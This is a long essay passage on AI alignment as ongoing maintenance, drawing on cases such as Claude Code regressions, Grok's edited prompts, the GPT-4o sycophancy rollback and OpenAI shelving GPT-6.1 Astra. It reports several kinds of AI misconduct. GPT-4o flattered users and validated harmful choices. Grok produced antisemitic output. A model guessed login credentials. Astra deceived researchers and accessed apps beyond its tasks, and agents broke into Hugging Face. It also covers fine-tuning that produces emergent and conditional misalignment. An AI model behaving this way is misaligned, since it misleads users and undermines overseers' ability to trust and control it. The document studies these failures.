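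Anthropic promised more sensitive tests and said it would run them continuously on the live service. Mike Hearn, a commenter quoted in InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025), thought the company relied too heavily on such tests and noticed an apparent lack of unit tests, small automatic checks on individual pieces of code. His complaint is sensible for a serving fault, because a check on the calculation itself can reveal that the most likely candidate is missing, while a benchmark shows only the blurred effect on many answers. But the compiler bug came and went depending on what else the chips were doing, so a unit test might have missed it too.

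### Claude Code in the spring of 2026

Complaints returned in March 2026, this time about Claude Code. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced them to three changes in the product around the model. The changes did not affect businesses using Claude through its programming interface.

On March 4 Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default amount of thinking from high to medium, because the model sometimes thought for so long at the high setting that the program looked frozen. Users soon said that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting easier to find, but most people kept the default, and on April 7 Anthropic raised the default again.

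On March 26, engineers shipped a change that was supposed to delete old reasoning once from any session idle for more than an hour. A bug made the deletion repeat at every later turn. Claude kept working with less and less record of why it had chosen its current approach, and users found it forgetful and repetitive. Their usage allowances also ran out faster than they expected. Anthropic fixed the bug on April 10.

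On April 16, Anthropic added a line to the system prompt to make its new model, Opus 4.7, less wordy. The line limited text between tool uses to 25 words, and final answers to 100 unless the task needed more. Weeks of internal testing had shown no regressions. During the investigation, engineers ran a wider set of evaluations, removing lines from the prompt to see what each one did. One evaluation showed that the word limits caused a 3 percent drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic withdrew the line on April 20.

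The tests failed in a different way each time. Anthropic knew that less thinking would make results slightly worse but misjudged how much users would mind. The evaluations of the new prompt were too narrow. The deletion bug is the most worrying for anyone who relies on testing, because it got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software test and everyday use by staff. It occurred only in sessions that someone had left idle, and two unrelated experiments made it hard to reproduce. Many staff were also using a different build of the program from the public one.

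Users had to show that something was wrong. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reports that Stella Laurenzo analyzed 6,852 Claude Code session files and found that the model had shifted from researching problems before editing code to editing first. The symptoms she reported fit the causes Anthropic later identified in its postmortem, though the postmortem does not confirm all her claims.

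*Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's early replies had implied that nothing was wrong and that users were largely to blame. Nolan also cites Dave Kennedy, who runs the security company TrustedSec and whose team measured a 47 percent drop in the quality of Claude's code. This figure and Anthropic's 3 percent measure different things. Anthropic isolated the effect of one instruction on one evaluation, while Kennedy's team tracked defects, security problems and unfinished tasks in its own work.

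Anthropic said it would have more of its staff use the public build, test every change to Claude Code's system prompt broadly on each model, and release risky changes gradually. It also said that users who sent in specific, reproducible examples ultimately made the fixes possible. These paying users were doing maintenance work on the product.

### Grok's instructions

The trouble with Claude Code was mostly that it became less competent. Similar edits can also change what a model is willing to say. The clearest public examples come from Grok, a chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X.

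Newsday (2025) reports that on May 14, 2025, an xAI employee changed Grok's system prompt to make it give a specific response on a political topic. Grok then brought up "white genocide" in South Africa when people asked about baseball, video games or a photograph from a dog show. xAI said the edit violated its policies and bypassed its review process. It restored the earlier prompt, began publishing its prompts and promised a 24-hour monitoring team. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) reports that in February xAI had blamed another employee for an edit that shielded Elon Musk and Donald Trump from criticism.

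On the night of July 7, an update to the code around Grok restored outdated instructions. Grok praised Hitler, made antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler", and xAI switched it off after 16 hours. To find the cause, engineers tested the effect of individual lines, much as Anthropic later did with its own prompt. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reproduces the lines they blamed, which included a statement that Grok was not afraid to offend people who are politically correct, and instructions to reply like a human, keep things engaging and reflect the tone of the post it was answering. None of the lines was an instruction to be antisemitic, but when a thread already contained hateful posts, Grok matched them.

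xAI described this as an accident. It had also been editing the prompt deliberately in the same days, with new instructions to assume that viewpoints from the media were biased and not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims if there was evidence for them, according to Fortune (2025). Outsiders can't easily separate the effects, because the published record is incomplete. One of the lines that xAI blamed does not appear in the prompt history it had released, as Willison, in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, points out. He recommends publishing each new prompt automatically when it goes into use.

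New York Times reporters measured the effect of xAI's system prompts by asking Grok 41 political questions under prompts the company had used at different times. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers* summarizes the experiment. Grok declined to say whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016 when it ran with a prompt from May, but named the left when it ran with one from July. By July 11, xAI's updates had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half the questions. A version for businesses that ran without these prompts was much more neutral.

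Prompts do not explain every change in Grok. In April 2025 it stopped repeating its earlier criticism of Musk and Trump, although xAI said the prompt had not changed. The cause could have been new weights or some other control that xAI had not disclosed.

Grok is also an example of how a changed world can affect a model's answers. When people asked Grok 4 for its surname, it searched the web, because it didn't have one, and found the viral "MechaHitler" meme, which came from Grok's own behavior the week before. In the explanation that Willison (2025) quotes, xAI described this problem and said that Grok 4 also sometimes looked up what Musk had said when someone asked for its opinion. According to The Decoder (2025), xAI edited the prompt to stop both behaviors and said it was working on a fix to the underlying model for the Musk searches, so for those searches the prompt edit was emergency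 maintenance.

### How many tasks a regression test needs

Regression testing means rerunning old tests after a change to check whether anything got worse. If an ordinary program passed a test yesterday and fails it today, something is probably wrong. A language model can answer the same question correctly once and incorrectly the next time even if nothing has changed, so testers have to compare success rates, and small differences are hard to detect.

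Suppose the old version of a coding agent completes 80 percent of its tasks and the new version 77 percent. The testers will accept a 5 percent chance of a false alarm when the versions are equally good, and they want an 80 percent chance of detecting a real drop of this size. If each version gets its own random set of tasks, the number needed for each is roughly:

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

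Here p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates, and 1.96 and 0.84 are the normal-distribution values for a 5 percent significance level and 80 percent power. The result is about 2,900 tasks per version. With only 500 each, the testers would miss the drop about four times in five, so a finding of "no significant regression" would be weak evidence that performance had not dropped.

Giving both versions the same tasks is much more efficient. Many tasks are easy for both or too hard for both, and the comparison then depends on the ones where the versions differ. If b is the share that only the old version completes and c the share that only the new one completes, the number of tasks is roughly:

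$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,[\,b + c - (b - c)^2\,]}{(b - c)^2}$$

| Design | Only the old version succeeds | Only the new version succeeds | Tasks needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate tasks for each version | – | – | about 2,900 per version |
| Same tasks, frequent disagreement | 10% | 7% | about 1,500 |
| Same tasks, rare disagreement | 5% | 2% | about 600 |

The drop is three percentage points in every row. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends paired comparisons like these and advises testers to work out beforehand whether a test is large enough to answer their question.

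Repeating each question also helps. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found that randomness in a model's answers typically adds more noise than the choice of questions. Averaging over repeated answers can therefore reveal differences several times smaller than a single answer to each question would. Without such measures, a model that gets half the questions right on a 164-question test has a standard error of about 4 points, so a three-point drop would be indistinguishable from noise.

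Published results are often less precise than they look. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that typical standard errors are 40 to 60 percent too small. If they are half what they should be, a drop that seems to be two standard errors is only one. The instrument includes a null test, in which researchers compare two samples of answers from the same model. A difference between the samples points to a problem with the measurement, since the model has not changed.

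Even with well-designed tests, a company that checks 200 behaviors at the 5 percent level should expect about 10 false alarms when nothing has changed, and somebody has to decide which ones to pursue. Some faults are also too rare for this method. In early August 2025, Anthropic's routing fault affected 0.8 percent of Sonnet 4 requests. If every one of those had failed, an 80 percent success rate would have fallen only to about 79.4 percent, and detecting that drop would take more than 60,000 separate tasks per version. Checking whether requests are reaching the right servers takes far less work.

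### Side effects of fine-tuning

Testers also have to guess which behaviors a change might affect, and fine-tuning makes this difficult. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on code with security holes. The models then wrote insecure code, as expected, but they also behaved in toxic and harmful ways when given general prompts. Researchers call this effect emergent misalignment. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), which builds on this experiment, reports that the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open model for programming.

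Betley and colleagues also fine-tuned models on secure code, and on insecure code presented as educational. Neither produced the effect, so flawed code alone was not enough to cause it. One plausible reading is that the models learned something more general from examples in which an assistant gave people dangerous code without warning them, but the comparison doesn't establish what they learned.

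More training can repair some of the damage. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) tested three remedies: diluting the bad examples with good ones, training the model on good examples afterwards, and inoculation prompting. In inoculation prompting, the bad examples include an instruction asking for the bad behavior, so that the model links the behavior to the instruction. All three remedies reduced or eliminated misaligned answers on standard test questions, such as how to make a quick buck.

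The misalignment returned when a prompt contained cues from the bad training data, such as insecure code. After inoculation prompting, a sentence that resembled the original instruction could trigger the misalignment, even if the sentence meant the opposite. Inoculation worked better when the model trained on its own responses or on examples that included reasoning, but some conditional misalignment remained.

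A company could easily mistake this for a successful repair. Its staff would see clean results on the standard tests and stop investigating, but the behavior might return if a customer's request resembled the bad examples. The best precaution is to keep those examples and write test prompts that resemble them. Anthropic could have done this when Mythos 5.1 guessed login credentials, because it had traced the habit to particular exercises. But companies usually train on good and bad examples mixed together, and if nobody has found the bad ones, testers don't know which cues to try.

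## Rolling back a bad update: GPT-4o in April 2025

Testers who don't know which cues to try may still sense that a model is behaving oddly. In April 2025, some of OpenAI's testers had this sense about an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. OpenAI released the update anyway and began withdrawing it three days after completing the release.

### Praise for almost anything

OpenAI began releasing the update on April 24 and finished the next day. Altman announced that the company had improved the model's intelligence and personality. Users immediately complained that ChatGPT had started to flatter them. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) describes a user who mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea and was told that it had potential. Live Science's *'Annoying' version of ChatGPT pulled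 after chatbot wouldn't stop flattering users* reports that the model also reassured people who said they had harmed animals or stopped taking their medication.

Researchers call this behavior sycophancy, the tendency to praise, agree with or validate users even when they are wrong. OpenAI acknowledged that, besides complimenting users, the updated model fueled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

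Flattery can be hard to recognize during a conversation. In *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up*, the journalist Sharon Goldman (2025) describes asking ChatGPT for feedback on an outline and getting a reply that called her material "a game-changer". She admits that this felt good until she began to wonder whether ChatGPT would ever tell her that her ideas were second-rate.

### How approval ratings tipped the balance

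The update combined several changes, including new ways of using feedback, memory of earlier conversations and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial when staff tested it separately. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Willison was surprised that OpenAI seemed to be using the ratings this way for the first time, since it had been collecting them for a couple of years.

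A thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, so the signal is often useful. But users tend to approve of answers that agree with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose someone asks about a weak business plan, and the model can give an honest answer or a flattering one. The main signal gives each answer a score p, users' ratings give it a score u, and w is the weight of the ratings. The total reward is:

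$$R = (1 - w)\,p + w\,u$$

The honest answer has p = 0.80 and u = 0.50, and the flattering one has p = 0.70 and u = 0.80. Engineers then consider two changes. One raises w from 0 to 0.2. The other gives the model a memory, which lets it flatter users more personally and raises the flattering answer's u to 0.95.

| Changes made | Reward for the honest answer | Reward for the flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
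| Neither | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Memory only | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Ratings only | 0.74 | 0.72 |
| Both | 0.74 | 0.75 |

With either change alone, the honest answer still scores higher, but with both, the flattering answer scores higher by 0.01. Reinforcement learning can turn this small difference into a strong tendency to flatter if the penalty for moving away from the starting model is weak. OpenAI has not published its real weights, and it found only that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases. Still, the example shows why developers need to test the combined model for the behavior in question, not just each change separately. OpenAI's launch process had no test for sycophancy.

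### What testers sensed before the launch

Engineers had made many candidate versions of the update and narrowed them to a handful with high scores for intelligence and safety. A version that staff called HH performed best in A/B tests. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred its answers and were more likely to return to it daily.

The Model Behavior team, which is responsible for ChatGPT's tone, then did its vibe check and said HH felt off. The model was too eager to keep conversations going and validated users in over-the-top language.

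Accounts differ on how clearly the testers identified the problem. According to OpenAI, nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing, and some testers worried more about tone and style. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. If the employees are right, OpenAI's main failure was in deciding what to do about a known problem, and better detection alone would not have prevented that failure.

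OpenAI trusted the good results from its other evaluations and the A/B test over the testers' impressions. But the A/B test was a poor check for flattery, because it measured whether users liked the model, and the new reward signal had trained the model on what users liked. A model that had learned to win approval by flattery could therefore do well on both.

Users may not want as much flattery as this suggests. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, had 1,500 people make economic and social decisions, some with a chatbot's help. When the researchers prompted the chatbot to be more sycophantic, participants found it less useful and less enjoyable. HH may have won its A/B test because of its other improvements, or because people enjoy flattery more in casual chats than when making decisions.

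OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) had included a rule against flattery since at least February 12, and Mowshowitz lists "Don't be sycophantic" among the user-level rules in that month's version. The rule could guide the testers' judgment, but no test measured whether the model followed it, so there was no score to compare with the A/B results.

### The repairs, in order

Staff watched early use and feedback for two days. By Sunday, April 27, they had decided to withdraw the update. Late that night they edited the system prompt, which reduced much of the harm while they prepared a rollback. A hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted the prompt from before and after the edit. The earlier version included an instruction to match the user's "vibe" and tone, according to Goldman, and the later version included the instruction "avoid ungrounded or sycophantic flattery".

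The rollback began on Monday and took about 24 hours because engineers wanted to keep the service stable. The same day, teams met in a war room at OpenAI's San Francisco offices to trace the cause. OpenAI then changed its launch process and, over the following months, its models.

| Date | Repair or change | Kind of maintenance |
|---|---|---|
| April 27, 2025 | Edit the system prompt | Emergency |
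| April 28–29 | Return to the version from late March | Corrective |
| Announced May 2 | Test for sycophancy before launches; let behavior problems block a launch; give hands-on testing more weight; explain even small updates to users | Preventive |
| August 7 | Release GPT-5, which OpenAI had trained to be less sycophantic | Corrective |
| October | Add tests for emotional reliance on ChatGPT | Preventive |
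| By November | Let users choose a personality, such as "friendly" or "candid" | Perfective |

Training GPT-5 against sycophancy counts as corrective maintenance because the Model Spec already ruled the behavior out. Offering users a choice of personalities is perfective maintenance because no single tone suits everyone. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the rollback, made the same point about the 500 million people who then used ChatGPT each week.

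The Model Behavior team noticed the fault first, but OpenAI withdrew the update only when users complained. Users could compare their conversations in public, and the A/B test included no such comparison. One compliment may look like kindness, but when hundreds of people post similar compliments that the model gave to very different ideas, the praise is plainly worthless. Staff then examined the reward signals, which only they could do.

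The rollback restored the March version of ChatGPT, called GG, which was also sycophantic. Altman conceded this when he wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot annoying. OpenAI kept GG because going back further would have lost its gains in mathematics, science and coding. In March, Altman had begun receiving strange emails from people who believed that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. The company was not then searching conversations for signs of psychological distress. GG remained in use while some users suffered serious harm, and families later sued OpenAI over several deaths.

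### The users who wanted GPT-4o back

GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o for most users on August 7, 2025, and many objected within hours. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, analyzed 1,482 English-language posts with the hashtag #Keep4o from the following week. About 27 percent expressed attachment to the model as a companion, and about 13 percent described depending on it for work. The posts came from only 381 accounts, so they show what committed protesters thought but don't measure how common their views were.

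Some of these users had lost the results of their own articulation work, the term Lai uses for the effort of learning GPT-4o's quirks, developing prompts and building routines around its answers. One user described GPT-4o as a partner in a creative business and complained that it had disappeared without notice. Lai argues that the loss of choice helped turn private grief into a protest about users' rights, although the study's statistical analysis shows only an association.

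OpenAI reversed course within 24 hours and brought GPT-4o back for paying customers, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*. OpenAI later estimated that 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to it. That would be about 1.2 million of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users.

The second withdrawal was slower. On January 29, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on February 13. By then only 0.1 percent of users chose it each day, and OpenAI had used feedback from users who liked it to adjust the personalities of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. The low share is weak evidence that people had stopped caring, since free users could no longer choose GPT-4o. Business customers kept it inside their custom chatbots until April 3, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, and developers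 could still use it through the API. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes people who tried to make their own substitutes.

*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) analysed roughly 57,000 posts from the movement and found that users also discussed notice periods, the pace of retirement and whether the replacements were ready. OpenAI did start giving longer notice. It gave users 15 days before GPT-4o's final withdrawal and, in May 2026, 30 days for GPT-4.5 and 90 for o3.

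### Are newer models less sycophantic?

OpenAI's newer models flatter people much less openly than GPT-4o did. While training GPT-5, the company scored answers for sycophancy and used the score as a reward signal. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the sycophancy score on a fixed set of test conversations fell from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's main model. In early tests with real users, sycophantic answers became 69 percent less common for free users and 75 percent less common for paying ones.

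Outside research supports this. Kirgis and colleagues ran 20-turn conversations in ChatGPT and rated how strongly each answer praised the user. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (Klem and Peters, 2026) reports average ratings of 1.66 for GPT-4o and 0.78 for GPT-5.

These measurements are best at detecting obvious flattery. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Goldman that training a model not to be sycophantic might only teach it to avoid sycophancy "when it'll be obvious". *GPT-5s are alive* raises the same worry about GPT-5's training, but accepts that subtler flattery was a large short-term improvement.

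Other tests find plenty of sycophancy in current models. Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *SPINE*, had an AI play a user who argues for a false belief for up to 25 turns. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra failed to hold the correct position on 25 percent of questions within five turns and on 65 percent within 25. It did better than the other three commercial models, the worst of which, Gemini 3.1 Pro, failed on 97 percent. In models whose reasoning the researchers could read, the correct answer often remained there when the model gave in. Few people argue this stubbornly, so the figures don't measure how often models yield in ordinary use, but they show that a short test can miss the problem.

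A model's answers can also depend on how people reach it. Klem and Peters gave four models the same accounts of personal conflicts in which other people had judged the writer to be at fault. The models were generally more likely to spare the writer's feelings in their consumer apps than through the programming interfaces that researchers normally use. DeepSeek was an exception on one measure, telling both sides of the same conflict that they were in the right 43 percent of the time in its app and 82.3 percent through its programming interface.

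A single sycophancy score can also hide large differences. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, tested eleven models on moral questions. GPT-5 mini changed its verdict 38 percentage points more often when a user confidently stated the opposite opinion, but less than 5 points more often when the user mildly questioned its answer. Claude Haiku 4.5 was more sensitive to the questioning. A company that tested only one kind of pushback could easily misjudge which model was steadier.

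Sycophancy has not declined steadily across the industry either. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) gives Google's Gemini models an average sycophancy score of 1.43 in generation 2.0, 1.83 in 2.5 and 1.48 in 3.0. Conlon and Schwardmann compared 54 models from eight companies and found no clear trend over time. OpenAI was still making GPT-6 less flattering in October 2026, eighteen months after the rollback.

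Commercial pressure can also push a company the other way. In October 2025 the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, warned staff that the safer new model wasn't connecting with users. An accompanying memo included a goal of increasing daily users by 5 percent by the end of the year.

### What made the rollback possible

OpenAI could replace HH with the March version for everyone in about a day because it had kept that version in working order and ran ChatGPT on its own servers. If it had published HH's weights, anyone with a copy could have kept running the flattering model.

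The fault was also easy to see. HH's praise was extreme and had appeared suddenly, so users could compare it with the answers they had received a few days earlier. GG's flattery was milder, and GG remained the default for months.

Finally, HH had been fully available for only three days, so few users had built much work or many friendships around it. GPT-4o as a whole had been in ChatGPT for 15 months when OpenAI first withdrew it, and the company reversed that decision within a day. Replacing a model may take much the same technical work in both cases, but it disrupts users more the longer they have had the model. Detecting a bad update early therefore makes it easier to roll back, as well as limiting the harm.

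### A successful repair or a failure of prevention?

The episode went well if judged only as a repair of HH. OpenAI acted within days, explained the likely cause in detail and changed its launch process. Willison compared OpenAI's explanation to a good postmortem of a service outage.

OpenAI had several chances to prevent GPT-4o's sycophancy. A researcher had identified the danger of sycophantic models in 2021, Anthropic had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022, and OpenAI had a written rule against it and a warning from its own testers. Adler argues in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now* that the company should have had tests for sycophancy.

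OpenAI's defenders could say that this criticism relies on hindsight. Testers may often feel that a new model is slightly off, and a company that blocked every such model would also block good ones. OpenAI has not published how often its testers' doubts prove justified, so outsiders can't tell how seriously it should have taken the warning at the time. The lack of a sycophancy test is harder to excuse, because the company had already decided that sycophancy was wrong.

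OpenAI's failure to prevent the fault is not an argument against seeing alignment as upkeep, since maintenance includes preventive work. The case does show a problem with judging upkeep by the speed of repairs. OpenAI removed HH quickly but left a milder form of the same fault in place, which a record of response times would not show.

Adler also asks what a sycophancy test would have shown if OpenAI had run one. HH might have passed a test with short, simple questions, and even if it had scored badly, someone would have had to decide whether the score was bad enough to stop the launch. But a test would have given the Model Behavior team a score to weigh against the A/B results.

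## Status and resources of upkeep inside AI companies

OpenAI released HH even though its Model Behavior team said it felt off. Some people would attribute this to status. They hold that upkeep gets less money, staff and prestige than building new things, much as Jackson complains that people rank repairers below inventors. For AI companies, the claim is that upkeep gets less of all three than capability work, and that deployed models behave worse as a result. But upkeep could get less without making models behave worse, because some kinds of upkeep may need only a small team.

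### Model work and data work

The best-known evidence comes from Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues (2021), in *Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work*. Between May and July 2020, these Google researchers interviewed 53 people who built AI systems for purposes such as detecting cancer, landslides and poaching. Twenty-three participants worked in India or on projects there, 16 in the United States and 14 in East or West Africa. Most were engineers or startup founders. The study's title quotes a participant who worked in Indian healthcare.

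Data work means collecting, labeling, cleaning and documenting the examples that a model learns from. Participants described building models as the way to get ahead, since a new model could bring publications, citations and job offers. Improvements to data were harder to track, and employers seldom rewarded them. Clients and funders were also reluctant to pay for good data.

The researchers use the term "data cascade" for a data problem that compounds and does damage later. For example, a team trains a model to detect eye disease on clean images, and it scores well. In a clinic, specks of dust get onto the images and the model fails. The team then has to work out why, and may have to collect its data again. Some cascades took two or three years to appear. Forty-nine of the 53 participants (92 percent) had experienced at least one, and 24 had experienced two or more.

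| Trigger | Participants who reported it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Messy physical conditions | 54.7% | Slight camera movements stopped a system from detecting traffic violations |
| Too little knowledge of the subject | 43.4% | A model predicted poaching sites from data that left out most attacks |
| Conflicting rewards | 32.1% | A health worker lost interest in careful data entry because it never raised her or his pay |
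| Poor documentation | 20.8% | A robotics team lost four months of medical data |

Conflicting rewards are the most relevant trigger here. Developers often had nurses, forest patrollers or farmers collect data on top of their usual jobs without paying them properly for it. Some field workers made up data. Higher pay did not reliably solve the problem, because large payments sometimes led people to collect too much of one kind of data. One Indian health project got better data by showing collectors the quality of their entries as they worked.

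In the study, a participant in healthcare described errors that got through when nobody serviced the eye-scanning equipment every 12 months. The model's results got worse even though it had not changed.

The study is good evidence that data work had low prestige in these projects, but weaker evidence that low prestige caused the failures. It relies on developers' own explanations and has no comparison group of projects that rewarded data work well. Only 17 of the 53 participants reported conflicting rewards (8 of 14 in Africa, 7 of 23 in India and 2 of 16 in the United States). Dust and bad weather would also affect a well-paid team, although that team might prepare for them better. The interviews also predate ChatGPT and were with people who mostly built specialized systems.

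### OpenAI's 20 percent pledge

A well-known dispute over resources at an AI company concerns computing power. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a team, led by chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out within four years how to control AI systems much smarter than people. The company pledged "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to the problem.

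In *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Kahn (2024) reported that six people familiar with the team's work said it never received anything close to that amount. Managers set its budget every quarter and routinely refused its requests for extra chips between budgets. *Sam Altman and the Question of Trust at OpenAI*, a summary of Farrow and Marantz's 2026 article in The New Yorker, puts the team's share at 1 to 2 percent, often on the company's oldest hardware.

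The pledge was vague. One of Kahn's sources said the team never learned whether it meant 20 percent in each of the four years, 5 percent a year, or very little at first and most of it in the last year. OpenAI also expected other teams to work on the problem, so computing power given to those teams might also have counted toward the pledge.

Even on the most generous reading, the pledge covered only what OpenAI had secured by July 2023. The company's spending on computing has since grown about threefold a year, according to Josh You of Epoch AI, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. Suppose a company has 100 units of computing power in the first year, and its supply triples every year. Over four years it has:

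$$100 + 300 + 900 + 2{,}700 = 4{,}000 \text{ units}$$

If it gives safety research 20 units in each of those years, the total is 80 units, or 2 percent. A company could keep such a promise in full and still use only a small share of its computing power on the problem. Kahn's sources made the more serious complaint that OpenAI did not provide the amount it had promised.

In May 2024 Sutskever and Leike left, and OpenAI disbanded the team and moved its roughly 25 members to other jobs. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". At least eight more researchers had left by August, including the cofounder John Schulman, according to Fortune (2024). According to an earlier Fortune article (2024), many of OpenAI's new hires came from product, sales and marketing, whereas its early staff had come from AI research and safety.

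Office politics may explain part of this. Sutskever had voted to fire Altman in November 2023 and lost his influence when Altman returned. Five of Kahn's sources said the team's problems with computing power got worse after that, but another said the problems had existed from the beginning.

The episode also has limited relevance to upkeep because Superalignment studied future systems, and OpenAI described its work as additional to existing efforts to make ChatGPT safe. After Leike resigned, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, promised more testing of models in development and less emphasis on theories about later ones. Such testing is closer to preventive maintenance than Superalignment's research was, so closing the team could have helped upkeep. Less than a year later, however, OpenAI released HH without a test for sycophancy.

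### Safety's share of computing power in 2026

Better figures appeared in September 2026, when Anthropic published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. It measured how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee the company's AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Safety work used about 6 percent of the computing power for AI research and development in the week of July 13–20, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*.

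Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, by Josh You's estimate. If half of that went to research and development, and if safety work's six percent share in the week in July was typical, safety work cost about $300 million that quarter. At that rate it would cost $1.2 billion a year, more than twice what Anthropic spent on all its computing in 2023. The one-half is a guess, but spending on safety research has probably grown a great deal while remaining a small part of the total.

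Computing power is a poor measure of upkeep, though. A policy team can spend months rewriting a behavior specification and use almost none. Answering raters' questions and reading complaints also take very little. Staff hours and the number of people on call for failures would be more informative.

OpenAI has given a figure closer to upkeep. *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused some of its training of advanced models in August 2026 and said that new safety monitoring added about 20 percent to computing costs. Monitoring would then account for about a sixth of the total computing cost of a monitored activity. This figure isn't directly comparable with Anthropic's 6 percent, which is a share of all research and development, because it covers only the extra cost of one safeguard.

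### Researchers and everyone else

Complaints that safety has low status often combine the problems of very different workers. Capability researchers build stronger models. Alignment researchers study how to make models behave well, and those at the leading companies are well paid. Some of Kahn's sources asked for anonymity because they feared losing their OpenAI shares. The support staff, policy staff and contractors who answer complaints, revise rules and rate answers range from salaried lawyers to raters earning a median of $15 an hour.

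The Superalignment dispute was about how much computing power and influence alignment researchers had compared with the people building and selling products. It is not evidence of how OpenAI treated its raters. For the health worker in Sambasivan and colleagues' study, the problem was pay, which stayed at about 3,000 rupees a month however good the data was. A company could double its alignment researchers' computing power without improving anything for its contractors.

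Alignment researchers also have better ways to respond than raters do. Leike went to Anthropic, a direct competitor, and his criticism made the news. A rater who knows where a company's guidelines contradict each other can't easily sell that knowledge elsewhere, and may have signed an agreement not to discuss it.

Which workers matter most depends on the fault. Researchers found the training exercises that taught Mythos 5.1 to guess login credentials. A rater or a support worker is more likely to notice that two rules about medical answers conflict. Sambasivan and colleagues want employers to reward documentation, dataset repairs and "gluework" (the small jobs that hold a project together) in promotion decisions. This could help an engineer who maintains a test suite, but not a contractor with no prospect of promotion.

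### OpenAI shelves a model and fires three researchers

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The company had planned to launch the model in October and expected it to be much better at working without human help. In internal tests, the model disobeyed instructions, tried to deceive researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks, according to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026).

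Behavior problems blocked this launch, which is strong evidence that capability work does not always take priority over alignment work. Seventeen months earlier, OpenAI had released HH despite doubts about its behavior. In between, it had decided that behavior problems could block a launch.

It was not an especially hard test of the company's priorities, however. Few businesses would want an agent that deceives them and opens applications without permission, so alignment and sales were both reasons to block the model. OpenAI also already had new products, having released GPT-6 Astra earlier in September and two other GPT-6 models the week before. Blocking a model that customers loved, as they did HH in its A/B test, would have been harder.

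On October 9, OpenAI said it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The three disagree. Balesni says he believes they lost their jobs for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press report. In their letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the researchers say Balesni took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material.

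Korbak said OpenAI objected to how he had communicated with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, and the company had brought in METR to investigate. Korbak said talking to METR was his job. Finding out why a system failed is part of repairing it, so this dispute concerns upkeep more directly than the one over Superalignment.

By OpenAI's account, it enforced a confidentiality rule that it might equally have enforced against a capability researcher, while by the researchers' account, it punished them for doing safety work. OpenAI has not published the details that would show which account is right. The three researchers also fear that how the company communicated about their dismissals has made colleagues less willing to disagree openly about safety. That could happen under either account, because people who don't know exactly what they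 are allowed to say may hold back even permitted criticism, and an outside investigator would then learn less about the next failure.

### Deadlines from the White House

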